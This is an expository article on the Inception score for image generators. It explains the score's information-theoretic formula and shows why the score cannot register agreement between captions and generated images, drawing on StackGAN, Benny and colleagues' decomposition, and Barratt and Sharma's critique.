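# Why the Inception score fails to measure agreement between text and generated images

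## What does the Inception score compute?

The Inception score is an automatic score for computer programs that generate images. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as a stand-in for human judges, and *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) described it as the most widely used measure for image generators. To compute it, a researcher runs a large set of generated images through an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures under labels such as "airliner" or "fox squirrel". The score is high when the classifier gives each image one clear label and gives many different labels across the set.

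Researchers have used the Inception score to evaluate some text-to-image generators, which produce a picture to match a short description, called the caption. One can judge the pictures by their quality (whether they are sharp and could pass for photographs), their diversity (how much they differ in pose, background and so on) and their text-image agreement (how well they show what the caption says). A generator can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. If the caption is "a red bird with black wings", a sharp picture of a yellow bird has quality without agreement, while a smudge of red with two black patches partly agrees with the caption but has hardly any quality. A generator that returns the same flawless picture of a red bird with black wings every time has quality and agreement but no diversity.

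The Inception score is about quality and diversity; the caption does not appear in its formula.

### The classifier

The Inception score is named after Inception, a family of image classifiers from Google that first appeared in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced the version that the score uses. That version was trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them quite narrow, such as hartebeest and Japanese spaniel.

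The network takes in an image of 299 by 299 pixels. Its layers condense the image into 2,048 numbers, and a last layer turns these into 1,000 numbers $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$, one for each label. A function with the name softmax then converts them into probabilities:

$$p(k|x) = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \exp(z_i)}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $k$ is a label. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. For a good picture of an airliner, the network might put 0.9 on "airliner" and spread the remaining 0.1 over the other 999 labels. For a blurred picture, it might put 0.2 on each of several vehicles. The network has no output for "none of these", so even an image of random noise gets 1,000 probabilities that add up to 1.

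### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Three quantities from information theory turn these probabilities into a score. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution leaves us. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one label has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, if all $K$ labels are equally likely. For 1,000 labels, the maximum is about 6.9, or about 10 bits with base-2 logarithms. Barratt and Sharma found that the entropy of the network's output averaged 1.97 bits for ImageNet photographs and 6.51 bits for random noise. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of labels, which is easier to picture. This number is ten for a distribution spread evenly over ten labels, and lower for an uneven distribution over the same ten.

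The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ departs from another distribution $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value, so the order matters.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable, here the image, reduces uncertainty about another, here the label. If the network returned the same probabilities for every image, knowing the image would not reduce our uncertainty about the label, and the mutual information would be 0. If the network gave each image its own label with certainty, knowing the image would remove all the uncertainty.

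### The formula

Write $p(y|x)$ for the network's label probabilities on a single image $x$, and $p(y)$ for the average of these over all the images that the generator produces. The Inception score is

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}(p(y|x) \,\|\, p(y))\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over images. In words: measure how far each image's label distribution departs from the label distribution of the whole set, average these divergences, and exponentiate. Salimans and colleagues added the exponential only to make the values easier to compare.

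Barratt and Sharma show that the logarithm of the score is exactly the mutual information between image and label. The proof takes one line. Split the logarithm of the fraction inside the KL divergence into a difference, and use the fact that averaging $p(y|x)$ over all images gives $p(y)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y|x) \ln \frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)} = -\sum_y p(y) \ln p(y) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_y p(y|x) \ln p(y|x)\Big]$$

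The right-hand side is an entropy minus an average entropy, so

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = I(y;x) = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

$H(y)$ is the entropy of the labels across the whole set, and it is large when the images spread over many labels. $H(y|x)$ is the average label entropy of the single images, and it is small when the network gives most of the probability to one label for each image. The score therefore combines diversity with quality, but it measures quality only by the classifier's confidence. Because $y$ is the label the network predicts, whether or not it is correct, a strange brown blob confidently labeled "hartebeest" counts as a clear hartebeest.

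The identity also means that the score equals the effective number of labels across the whole set divided by the effective number of labels the network considers plausible for a typical image. A set scores 25 if it covers 100 labels evenly and the network splits its probability equally among four labels for each image. A set that covers only 25 labels evenly gets the same score if the network puts all its probability on one label for each image.

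The bounds follow at once. Entropy is never negative and $H(y)$ is at most $\ln 1000$, so $\ln \mathrm{IS}$ cannot exceed $\ln 1000$. And since knowing the image cannot on average increase uncertainty about the label, $H(y|x)$ is at most $H(y)$, and $\ln \mathrm{IS}$ is at least 0. Hence

$$1 \le \mathrm{IS} \le 1000$$

A generator scores 1 if the network returns the same probabilities for all its images. It scores 1,000 if the network assigns each image a single label with certainty and all 1,000 labels appear equally often. For a classifier with $K$ labels, the maximum score is $K$.

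Real photographs score far below the maximum. Using a version of the network then common for computing the score, Barratt and Sharma obtained about 63 for 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. They obtained 11.24 for CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs (32 by 32 pixels) of ten kinds of object. The CIFAR-10 score can exceed ten because the network uses ImageNet's finer labels, which divide cats, for example, into several breeds.

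### A small example

Take a classifier with three labels, bird, boat and dog, and a generator that has produced three pictures. The network gives these probabilities, in the order bird, boat, dog:

- picture A: 0.8, 0.1, 0.1
- picture B: 0.1, 0.8, 0.1
- picture C: 0.2, 0.2, 0.6

The average over the three is 0.367 for bird, 0.367 for boat and 0.267 for dog. The divergence of picture A from this average is

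$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.367} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.367} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.267} \approx 0.396$$

Picture B also gives 0.396, by symmetry, and picture C, the dog classified with less confidence, gives 0.244. The mean of the three is 0.345, so the Inception score is $e^{0.345}$, or about 1.41, on a scale from 1 to 3. Subtracting the entropies gives the same mean: $H(y) - H(y|x) = 1.088 - 0.743 = 0.345$.

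Now keep A and B and replace only picture C.

| Picture C | Its probabilities | $H(y)$ | $H(y\|x)$ | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a doubtful dog | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.088 | 0.743 | 1.41 |
| a clear dog | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.099 | 0.639 | 1.58 |
| a second clear bird | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.918 | 0.639 | 1.32 |

Replacing the unclear picture of a dog with a clearer one raises the score, but replacing it with a perfectly clear picture of a bird lowers the score, because the set loses more in variety than it gains in clarity. A picture's contribution to the score therefore depends on the other pictures in the set.

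### From a generator to a number

In practice nobody knows $p(y)$ exactly, and researchers estimate it from samples. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Generate a large number of images. Salimans and colleagues recommend 50,000.
2. Scale each image to 299 by 299 pixels and run it through the network to get its label probabilities.
3. Divide the images at random into ten equal groups, so 5,000 in each.
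4. Within a group, average the probabilities label by label. This average, $\hat p(y)$, is the group's estimate of $p(y)$.
5. Compute the KL divergence of each image's probabilities from $\hat p(y)$, take the mean over the group's $N$ images, and exponentiate:

$$\mathrm{IS} \approx \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x^{(i)}) \,\|\, \hat p(y)\big)\Big)$$

6. Report the mean of the ten group scores together with their standard deviation.

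Step 1 uses a large number of images because part of the score measures diversity, which a handful of images cannot show. A group of $N$ images can never score above $N$, however varied the generator is. The ten groups in step 3 are the default in the scoring script *inception score*.

For example, *Text to Image Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports a score of 3.86 ± 0.02, computed this way, for a generator of flower pictures. The 0.02 is the spread between ten groups of pictures from one trained generator. It does not measure how much the score would change if somebody trained the same generator again from a different random start.

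### Why Salimans and colleagues proposed it

The Inception score came out of work on generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks that improve by training against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. This training produces good pictures, but Salimans and colleagues point out that a GAN does not minimise any single quantity that could be compared between two models.

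The researchers asked raters on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to tell generated images from real ones. The results depended on the set-up of the task and on how motivated the raters were. When the researchers told raters about their mistakes, the raters became better at spotting flaws and the same generator did worse, whereas an automatic measure would give the same result each time.

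"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" bases the score on two requirements. An image with a meaningful object in it should have a label distribution of low entropy, and a generator that varies its output should have an overall label distribution of high entropy. The formula combines the two. None of the generators in the paper drew from captions. Their input was random noise, and some were trained with the help of class labels. The two requirements are sensible for such generators, which have no text for their images to match.

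"Improved Techniques for Training GANs" tested the score against human judgment on CIFAR-10. Raters saw a mix of half real images and half images from the paper's best generator, and they classified 78.7% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. When the generated half included only the top 1% of samples by Inception score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so the high-scoring images were harder to tell from real ones.

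This result modestly supports the score. The raters still did much better than chance on the selected images, and they were not especially good at spotting generated images, since the researchers could classify more than 95% of the unfiltered images correctly. The filter also compares pictures from a single generator, so the result doesn't show whether a higher score picks out the better of two generators. The evidence for that is mainly the researchers' own impression that the score matched their view of the pictures, along with the observations that real images scored highest and that partly collapsed generators, which keep producing nearly the same image, scored low. Most importantly, the raters judged only whether each image was real or generated. CIFAR-10 has no captions, so the experiment could not have tested agreement with a text.

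Salimans and colleagues recommend the Inception score only as a "rough guide" to models trained by an independent criterion. They warn that optimising the score directly leads to adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier labels with great confidence even though a person sees nothing in them that matches the label.

### How text-to-image research took it over

Text-to-image researchers adopted the score within months. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *StackGAN*, presented a generator that works in two stages. The first produces a rough image of 64 by 64 pixels from the caption, and the second uses that image and the caption to produce a detailed version of 256 by 256. To compare the generator with earlier systems, they computed the Inception score from 30,000 images per model on three collections of captioned photographs, which became the standard tests of the following years.

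| Collection | Photographs | Captions per photograph | Classifier for the score | StackGAN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 11,788, of 200 bird species | 10 | fine-tuned on birds | 3.70 |
| Oxford-102 | 8,189, of 102 kinds of flower | 10 | fine-tuned on flowers | 3.20 |
| MS-COCO | about 120,000, of everyday scenes | 5 | standard, with ImageNet's labels | 8.45 |

For MS-COCO, Zhang and colleagues used the same network as Salimans and colleagues, as their published code, *StackGAN inception model*, confirms. The score fits this dataset only loosely, because the formula treats one dominant label per image as the ideal, whereas a photograph in MS-COCO often shows several objects against a busy background. *TISE* (2021), a study of how researchers evaluate text-to-image systems, counts applying the score to scenes with several objects as a misuse.

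Birds and flowers pose a different difficulty. If a classifier's labels don't separate the 200 species, its output can't show whether a generator draws all of them or only a few. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on the new photographs with new labels. *Text to Image Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, which follows their example, reports that only the last block of layers and the final label layer change, while all earlier layers keep their values from ImageNet.

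Published accounts disagree about which species the networks were fine-tuned to recognize. According to *Fine-grained Text to Image Synthesis* (2024), researchers usually split the bird classes into 150 for training and 50 for testing, and the flower classes into 82 and 20. *Text to Image Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks* says the classifier is trained to recognize the test classes. *Photographic Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Hierarchically-nested Adversarial Network* (2018), which reuses the networks that Zhang and colleagues supplied, says they were fine-tuned on the training sets. The score cannot exceed the number of labels, so its maximum for the birds is 50 on the first account and 150 on the second.

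Inception scores can therefore be compared only when they come from the same classifier. StackGAN scores 8.45 on MS-COCO and 3.70 on birds, but this does not show that it is better at street scenes than at birds, since the two scores are on different scales. Scores for the same system can also differ on a single dataset. Zhang and colleagues report 3.20 for StackGAN on flowers, while *Text to Image Synthesis Using Generative Adversarial Networks* reports 3.71 for a re-creation of it. The second paper used both a newly trained generator and a new classifier, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to each.

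When Zhang and colleagues adopted the Inception score, they noted its main limitation for judging images generated from text. They wrote that it "cannot reflect whether the generated images are well conditioned" on the captions, and they also asked ten people to rank the images. *Fine-grained Text to Image Synthesis* still used the score on birds and flowers in December 2024.

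## Why can the score not register the text?

Zhang and colleagues warn that the score cannot reflect how well images match their captions. This is because the formula uses only the images, so the score cannot depend on which caption belongs to which image.

### Shuffling the captions

Suppose a generator has drawn one image for each of $N$ captions, which gives the pairs $(t_1, x_1), \dots, (t_N, x_N)$. If we shuffle the captions, image $x_i$ gets the caption $t_{\pi(i)}$, where $\pi$ is a reordering of the numbers from 1 to $N$. The classifier takes only the image as input, so every image keeps its label probabilities. The average of these probabilities and each KL divergence from that average also stay the same, so the score is the same for every reordering.

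Text-image agreement can change completely without changing the Inception score. Suppose there are four clear pictures, of a dog, a cat, a bus and a pizza, and four captions that name them. There are 24 ways to assign one caption to each picture. One makes all four pairs correct, six make two correct, eight make one correct, and nine make none correct. If the classifier recognises each picture with certainty, the Inception score is 4 in all 24 cases.

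The Inception score would fail to measure agreement with the text for any number of images, even if its classifier never made a mistake. This is a more serious problem than imprecision, which more images or a better classifier would reduce.

The current software version of *inception score* accepts only a batch of images as input. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, from the same library, compares a source with a target, such as an image with a text. Scrambling the file that pairs images with captions would therefore change the CLIP score but not the Inception score.

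The captions affect the Inception score only through the images. The generator uses the captions to make the images, so different captions lead to different images, which can have a different score. But once the images exist, we could delete the captions and still compute the same score. In probability terms, the label is independent of the caption given the image.

### Two factors that hide each other

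*Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (Benny, Galanti and colleagues, 2020) uses this independence to show where the score loses the information about the match. The paper studies class-conditional generators, which receive the name of a class instead of a sentence. Here $C$ is the condition (the class that the generator is told to draw), $X$ is the image and $Y$ is the classifier's label.

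The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to split up what the image and the condition together tell us about the label:

$$I(X,C;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(C;Y|X) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C)$$

The term $I(C;Y|X)$ is what the condition could still tell us about the label if we already had the image. It is zero, because the classifier computes the label probabilities from the image and nothing else. This leaves

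$$I(X;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(X;Y|C)$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the Inception score. Exponentiating turns the sum into a product:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \mathrm{BCIS} \times \mathrm{WCIS}, \qquad \mathrm{BCIS} = e^{I(C;Y)}, \qquad \mathrm{WCIS} = e^{I(X;Y|C)}$$

The between-class Inception score (BCIS) is computed by averaging the label probabilities of all the images generated for each condition, such as "dog", and then taking the ordinary Inception score of these averages. It is high if different conditions lead to different labels.

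The within-class Inception score (WCIS) is the geometric mean of the Inception scores computed separately on the images for each condition. It is high if images generated for the same condition get different labels, for example if a generator given "dog" produces a dog one time and a bus the next. A good class-conditional generator should therefore have a high BCIS and a low WCIS.

Writing the logarithms as entropies shows why the product contains no trace of the condition:

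$$\ln \mathrm{BCIS} = H(Y) - H(Y|C), \qquad \ln \mathrm{WCIS} = H(Y|C) - H(Y|X)$$

Only the term $H(Y|C)$, the uncertainty about the label when we know the condition, involves the condition. It is subtracted in one expression and added in the other, so it cancels when we add them. Computing either factor requires knowing each image's condition, but only BCIS measures how much the condition determines the label, while WCIS measures the variety of labels that remains when the condition is fixed. If a generator starts drawing the wrong classes at random while its overall mix of pictures stays the same, BCIS falls and WCIS rises by the same factor, so their product stays constant.

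Neither factor can be below 1, so neither can exceed the Inception score. But a generator with an Inception score of 300 can still have a BCIS of 1, which would mean that the classes it is told to draw have no effect on the labels of its pictures.

Benny and colleagues tested this by running a version of the earlier caption shuffle on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used 10,000 real images, 1,000 of each digit, and treated the true digit as the condition. They then shuffled the conditions among a growing, randomly chosen share of the images to imitate a generator that gets steadily worse at following instructions.

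Before any shuffling, the Inception score was 9.86, BCIS was 9.52 and WCIS was 1.04. As the share of shuffled images grew, the Inception score stayed constant, BCIS dropped at once and WCIS climbed. The published curves are a plot without a table of values, but one can calculate what the theorem predicts for ten equally common digits and a classifier that never errs:

| Share of images shuffled | Images with the right condition | BCIS | WCIS | IS |
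|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 91% | 6.06 | 1.65 | 10 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.87 | 5.35 | 10 |
| all | 10% | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The calculation also explains the sudden drop in BCIS. When nine images in ten have the right condition, BCIS has lost about 40% of its value, because a few errors spread across nine wrong digits add a lot of uncertainty. BCIS is therefore sensitive to bad conditioning, but it does not directly give the share of correct images.

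### Four captions and four generators

The theorem also applies to captions, as long as each caption comes up many times. Suppose a researcher tests generators with only four captions, "a dog", "a cat", "a bus" and "a pizza", and uses each of them equally often. All the pictures are perfectly recognisable, and the classifier always labels them correctly. Consider four generators:

- The faithful generator always draws what the caption names.
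- The random generator draws one of the four things at random, whatever the caption.
- The half-faithful generator draws what the caption names half of the time, and otherwise draws one of the four at random.
- The swapping generator always draws a cat for "a dog", a dog for "a cat", a pizza for "a bus" and a bus for "a pizza".

Each generator produces the four kinds of picture equally often, so $H(Y) = \ln 4$. The classifier assigns each picture to one kind with probability 1, so $H(Y|X) = 0$. Every generator therefore has an Inception score of 4. To get BCIS and WCIS, we only need $H(Y|C)$.

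For the faithful generator, the caption settles the label, so $H(Y|C) = 0$. For the random generator, the caption says nothing about the label, so $H(Y|C) = \ln 4$. The half-faithful generator takes slightly more work. It draws the right thing with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$ and each of the three wrong things with probability 0.125, which gives

$$H(Y|C) = -0.625 \ln 0.625 - 3 \times 0.125 \ln 0.125 \approx 1.074$$

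Its BCIS is $e^{1.386 - 1.074}$, or about 1.37, and its WCIS is $e^{1.074}$, or about 2.93.

| Generator | Correct pictures | BCIS | WCIS | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faithful | 100% | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| half-faithful | 62.5% | 1.37 | 2.93 | 4 |
| random | 25% | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| swapping | 0% | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Reporting BCIS in place of the Inception score would not fully solve the problem. BCIS puts the generators in the first three rows in the right order, but it gives the swapping generator, which never draws a correct picture, the same score as the faithful one.

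### Dependence is not agreement

The swapping generator gets the maximum BCIS because mutual information measures only how well one variable predicts another. If we know that the caption was "a dog", we can predict with certainty that the swapping generator's picture will be labelled "cat". The mismatch doesn't affect the calculation, and BCIS would stay the same if we renamed the labels or replaced them with numbers. So a high BCIS shows that the pictures depend on the captions, but not that they show what the captions describe.

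This is sensible for some generators. Benny and colleagues also evaluate InfoGAN, which learns from unlabelled pictures and sorts them into its own categories. Nobody decided beforehand that category 3 should mean "ship", so it would be unfair to penalise InfoGAN for putting ships in category 7. English words, unlike these categories, have fixed meanings, so someone who types "a dog" expects a picture of a dog.

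The gap between dependence and agreement also appears in trained generators. Benny and colleagues compared several class-conditional GANs on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object. They included ACGAN, which is trained with an extra classifier that checks for the requested class, and SGAN, which they modified to accept a class as input. In this table, "correct class" means that a separate classifier gave the picture the requested label.

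| Generator | IS | BCIS | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACGAN | 7.01 | 6.36 | 75.43% |
| SGAN | 6.84 | 2.71 | 11.27% |

The Inception scores of ACGAN and SGAN differ by only 2%, although ACGAN usually draws the right class and SGAN does hardly better than chance, which would be 10%. SGAN's BCIS is 2.71, but it would be close to 1 if the pictures were independent of the requested class. The class evidently influences what SGAN draws, but it hardly makes the right kind of object more likely. BCIS is much more informative than the Inception score here, though a reader who saw only SGAN's BCIS would still overestimate how often it gets the class right.

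A low BCIS is better evidence about accuracy than a high one. Suppose 90% of a generator's images for the four captions above show the right thing, and its labels are evenly spread. Its uncertainty $H(Y|C)$ is largest when the errors are divided equally among the three wrong labels, which gives the lowest possible BCIS, about 2.59. With evenly spread labels, a BCIS of 2 therefore rules out an accuracy of 90%. No BCIS can establish an accuracy of 90%, because the swapping generator reaches the maximum score with an accuracy of zero.

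To measure agreement even at the level of classes, we need to know the right label for each caption. Sommer and Iosifidis (2019), in *Text-to-Image Synthesis Method Evaluation Based on Visual Patterns*, used such labels to test four text-to-image generators on CUB. They generated pictures from about 30,000 captions describing 50 species of birds and checked whether the bird classifier recognised the species described in each caption. It did so for between 12% and 23% of the pictures, where guessing would give 2%. The Inception scores of the same pictures ranged from 4.00 to 4.53, and nobody could tell from those values that the classifier had given at least three quarters of the birds the wrong species label. Both measures used the same classifier, but only the accuracy compares its labels with the right answers.

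### Faithful images with a low score

The examples so far are about high scores for images that do not match their captions. The opposite error is just as easy to construct. Test a perfect generator only on captions about dogs, such as "a dog asleep on a sofa" and "a dog running along a beach". If the classifier has one label for dogs and gives it to every picture with certainty, the Inception score is 1, the lowest possible value, although every picture shows exactly what its caption describes. (ImageNet's finer labels would raise the score, but only by separating breeds that the captions do not mention.)

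The score can even favour the less faithful of two generators. Go back to the four captions, but let 70% of the test captions be "a dog" and 10% each "a cat", "a bus" and "a pizza". The faithful generator now produces 70% dogs, and its Inception score is

$$e^{-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1 \ln 0.1} \approx 2.56$$

The random generator still draws each of the four things equally often and still scores 4. When a generator follows its captions, its labels are only as varied as the captions. A researcher who uses the score to choose between these two generators will therefore pick the random one, whose images don't depend on the text.

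Nasir, Jha and colleagues (2019) ran into a related problem in *Text2FaceGAN*. They trained a generator to draw faces from descriptions of features such as hair, lips and eyebrows. The training pictures came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and an algorithm wrote the captions from lists of facial features. They used the celebrities' identities as the labels for computing the Inception score. The score was 1.4 ± 0.7 over five evaluations, although they judged the pictures to be good and close to the descriptions.

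They say this is because the captions don't determine the labels. Two celebrities can have almost the same caption, for example if both are smiling young women with straight brown hair, an oval face and lipstick. A generator that follows this caption perfectly may draw a face that resembles either of them, so the label varies for reasons unrelated to the text.

The explanation is convincing, but the value of 1.4 is weak evidence for it. The researchers judged the agreement between text and images only by eye. The paper's formula for the Inception score also omits the exponential. If they computed the value that way, 1.4 is the logarithm of the score, which would be about 4. The spread of 0.7 also suggests this, because 1.4 minus 0.7 is less than 1, the lowest possible Inception score.

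A caption can also describe something that has no label. *Image Manipulation with Natural Language using Two-sided Attentive Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Zhu, Mogadala and Klakow, 2019) presents a system that edits a photograph of a bird to fit a description, for example by turning a black crow red. No species in CUB looks like a red crow, so a classifier trained on CUB should be unsure about the picture however realistic it is. Following the text therefore raises $H(Y|X)$ and tends to lower the Inception score.

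Zhu and colleagues checked this with the bird classifier published with StackGAN. For one photograph, it gave the correct species a probability of about 80%. For three edited versions, each made from a different description, it spread the probabilities almost evenly over the species. The check covered only one bird, and small flaws in the edited pictures could also have confused the classifier. Zhu and colleagues still consider the score suitable for ordinary text-to-image generation on CUB, where the captions describe species the classifier knows. For their own system, they asked people to rank the pictures instead.

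### What a label leaves out

Even if an image shows the right class, it may not match most of the caption. *FRABench and UFEval* (2025), a framework for evaluating generated text and images in detail, has separate criteria for whether an image shows the right objects, number of objects, colours, other attributes such as texture, size and shape, and actions. Missing or extra objects lower the rating. *TISE* adds position, and lists 15 words and phrases that express it in captions, including "above", "left", "behind" and "between". If the caption is "a dog behind a bicycle" and the image shows the dog in front, checking that both objects are present will not find the mistake.

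A class label records at most one of these things, the kind of object. Suppose the captions are "a red bus" and "a blue bus", and a generator always mixes up the colours. If the classifier outputs only "bus" for every picture, the label probabilities are the same as for a generator that gets the colours right. Any measure computed from these probabilities therefore gives both generators the same value, including the Inception score, BCIS and class accuracy, which would be 100% for both. Supplying the captions to the evaluation does not help if the classifier has discarded the colour.

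Captions that mention several objects cause a further problem, because an image's label probabilities must add up to 1. If a picture shows a dog and a cat equally clearly, the classifier cannot give both labels a probability near 1. Suppose the captions name every possible pair from dog, cat, bus and pizza, and a generator always draws both objects. If the classifier splits its probability equally between them, then $H(Y) = \ln 4$ and $H(Y|X) = \ln 2$, so the Inception score is 2. A generator that leaves out one of the two objects at random gets an Inception score of 4, because each of its pictures has one clear label. BCIS is 2 for both generators, so it does not detect the omission either.

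The score is a poor fit for scenes with several objects, even in real photographs. Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter (2019), in *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis*, ran the standard network on photographs from MS-COCO and gave examples of two kinds of failure. For some photographs, the label probabilities had very high entropy. Hinz and colleagues suggest this is because the photographs show more than one object, often off-centre, whereas ImageNet pictures usually have a single object in the middle. In the other examples, the network gave the same label to photographs of different objects and scenes, so the formula treats a varied set as one with little variety.

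These hand-picked examples don't show how common either failure is. But Hinz and colleagues also computed the score for samples of 30,000 real MS-COCO photographs and got 34.88, on a scale that goes up to 1,000. People wrote the MS-COCO captions to describe these photographs, so the agreement between text and image is about as good as it can be. One generator in their comparison, SD-GAN, has a published score of 35.69, slightly higher than the photographs' score.

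Even if BCIS used whole captions as the conditions, so that "a red bus" and "a blue bus" counted as different, the label would still omit the colour. There would also be too few images per caption. A typical test on MS-COCO uses tens of thousands of different captions and generates one image for each, so the average label probabilities for a caption are those of its one image. BCIS then equals the Inception score and WCIS equals 1, even if the generator draws at random. To avoid this, a researcher would have to generate many images per caption, or group the captions by class and ignore the rest of each caption. Benny and colleagues acknowledge that it is not clear how to extend their scores to text.

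## What did Barratt and Sharma criticise?

In "A Note on the Inception Score" (January 2018), Barratt and Sharma made five criticisms of the score, none of which concerns captions. They doubt that the score properly measures the quality and variety of images, and this doubt applies equally to generators that take no text. People who built text-to-image generators had already objected that the score ignores the text.

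Barratt and Sharma's note doesn't discuss captions because of how it sets up the problem. They treat a generator as a black box that a researcher can draw images from but knows nothing else about. Such a generator receives no prompt, so its images have no text to agree with. They list style transfer, sharpening low-resolution images and music among the uses of generative models, but not generating images from text. They also call for measures "that are not specific to applications", and agreement with a caption matters only in applications that use captions.

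### An example in which the truth loses

Before the five criticisms, Barratt and Sharma give an example that uses single numbers in place of images. The real data come from two equally common classes. Numbers in class 0 follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 2, and numbers in class 1 follow one with mean 1 and variance 2. The classes overlap, so a number near 0 could easily belong to either. To get the probability of class 1, the best possible classifier divides the density of class 1 at $x$ by the sum of the two densities, which simplifies to

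$$p(y=1|x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This probability is 0.5 at $x = 0$, 0.73 at $x = 1$ and above 0.9999 at $x = 10$. The classifier is most confident about numbers far from 0, which rarely occur in the real data.

A perfect generator would reproduce the real data, overlap included. The generator with the highest score instead outputs $-\infty$ half of the time and $+\infty$ the other half. Every output then has a certain label, the two labels are equally common, and the score is 2, the maximum for two labels. Barratt and Sharma name two more distributions that beat the true one without giving their scores, but these follow from the formula:

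| What the generator outputs | Score |
|---|---|
| the true distribution | 1.22 |
| a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 20 | 1.53 |
| numbers spread evenly between −100 and 100 | 1.97 |
| $-\infty$ or $+\infty$, half of the time each | 2 |

The true distribution scores lowest because the formula never compares generated data with real data. It gives higher scores to clear cases, even if the real data are full of unclear ones. The example shows that a generator can score higher by moving away from the real data. It doesn't show that ordinary generators drift towards such extremes, since they learn from real photographs and not from the score.

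### The five criticisms

**The score depends on the network's weights**, the internal numbers set by training. Training the same kind of classifier twice gives different weights, even if both networks are equally accurate, meaning that their most probable label is correct equally often on ImageNet photographs. Barratt and Sharma computed the score of the same real photographs with three versions of the Inception network.

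| Network | Accuracy | Score of CIFAR-10 | Score of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v2, TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.24 | 63.0 |
| Inception v3, Torch | 77.2% | 9.74 | 63.7 |
| Inception v3, Keras | 77.7% | 10.85 | 65.9 |

The last two networks are almost equally accurate, but the second produces a score 11.5% higher for the CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.5% higher for the ImageNet photographs. Barratt and Sharma conclude that differences of this size could easily account for the advances that researchers reported as a new state of the art.

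That conclusion goes a little beyond the table. It clearly shows that we can't compare two scores from different networks. If a researcher uses one network for all generators, however, much of the difference may cancel out, and the note doesn't test whether switching networks changes which of two generators wins. The networks also come from different software libraries, so chance in training may not be the only cause of the gaps. (The most common code for the score added a further oddity: its network had 1,008 outputs instead of 1,000.)

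**The score depends on how one groups the images.** Each of the usual ten groups has 5,000 images for 1,000 labels, or five per label, which Barratt and Sharma consider too few for a good estimate of the overall label distribution. They kept the total at 50,000 images and changed only the number of groups:

| Groups | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 9.91 | 9.89 | 9.81 | 9.67 | 9.09 |

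The scores fall because a small group's average fits its own images too well. For the $N$ images of a group with average $\hat p$, and for any other distribution $q$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \hat p) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term is never negative, so measuring the images against their own group's average gives a smaller divergence than measuring them against the whole set's average. The shortfall grows as the groups shrink. Averaging the groups' results after exponentiating has a weaker effect in the other direction, because the mean of several exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the mean exponent. With five groups the net change is 0.2%, so at ordinary settings splitting the images matters far less than the choice of network.

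**Barratt and Sharma criticised the use of the score beyond ImageNet.** They found that the label entropy of real CIFAR-10 photographs averages 4.66 bits, which is closer to that of random noise (6.51) than to that of ImageNet photographs (1.97). These values correspond to about 25 effective labels for CIFAR-10, 91 for noise and 4 for ImageNet. Real photographs of cats and trucks therefore clearly fail the score's requirement of low entropy.

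The network's labels also fit CIFAR-10 badly. The ten it predicted most often for that dataset included milk can, threshing machine and fox squirrel, none of which is a CIFAR-10 class. Barratt and Sharma explain another of the ten, "sorrel", as a garden herb, but ImageNet's sorrel is a reddish-brown horse, and CIFAR-10 contains horses, so this label is less strange than they suggest. They recommend the original score only for generators trained on ImageNet. For any other dataset, they want a classifier trained on that dataset. They acknowledge that others had made this point before. Salimans and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10 when they introduced it, so the criticism applies to their work too.

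**Researchers optimise the score indirectly.** Salimans and colleagues had warned against training a generator to maximise the score. Barratt and Sharma extend the warning to people who use it to decide when to stop training, which settings to keep or which design to publish. To show how far the score can rise without any improvement in the pictures, they altered images as follows:

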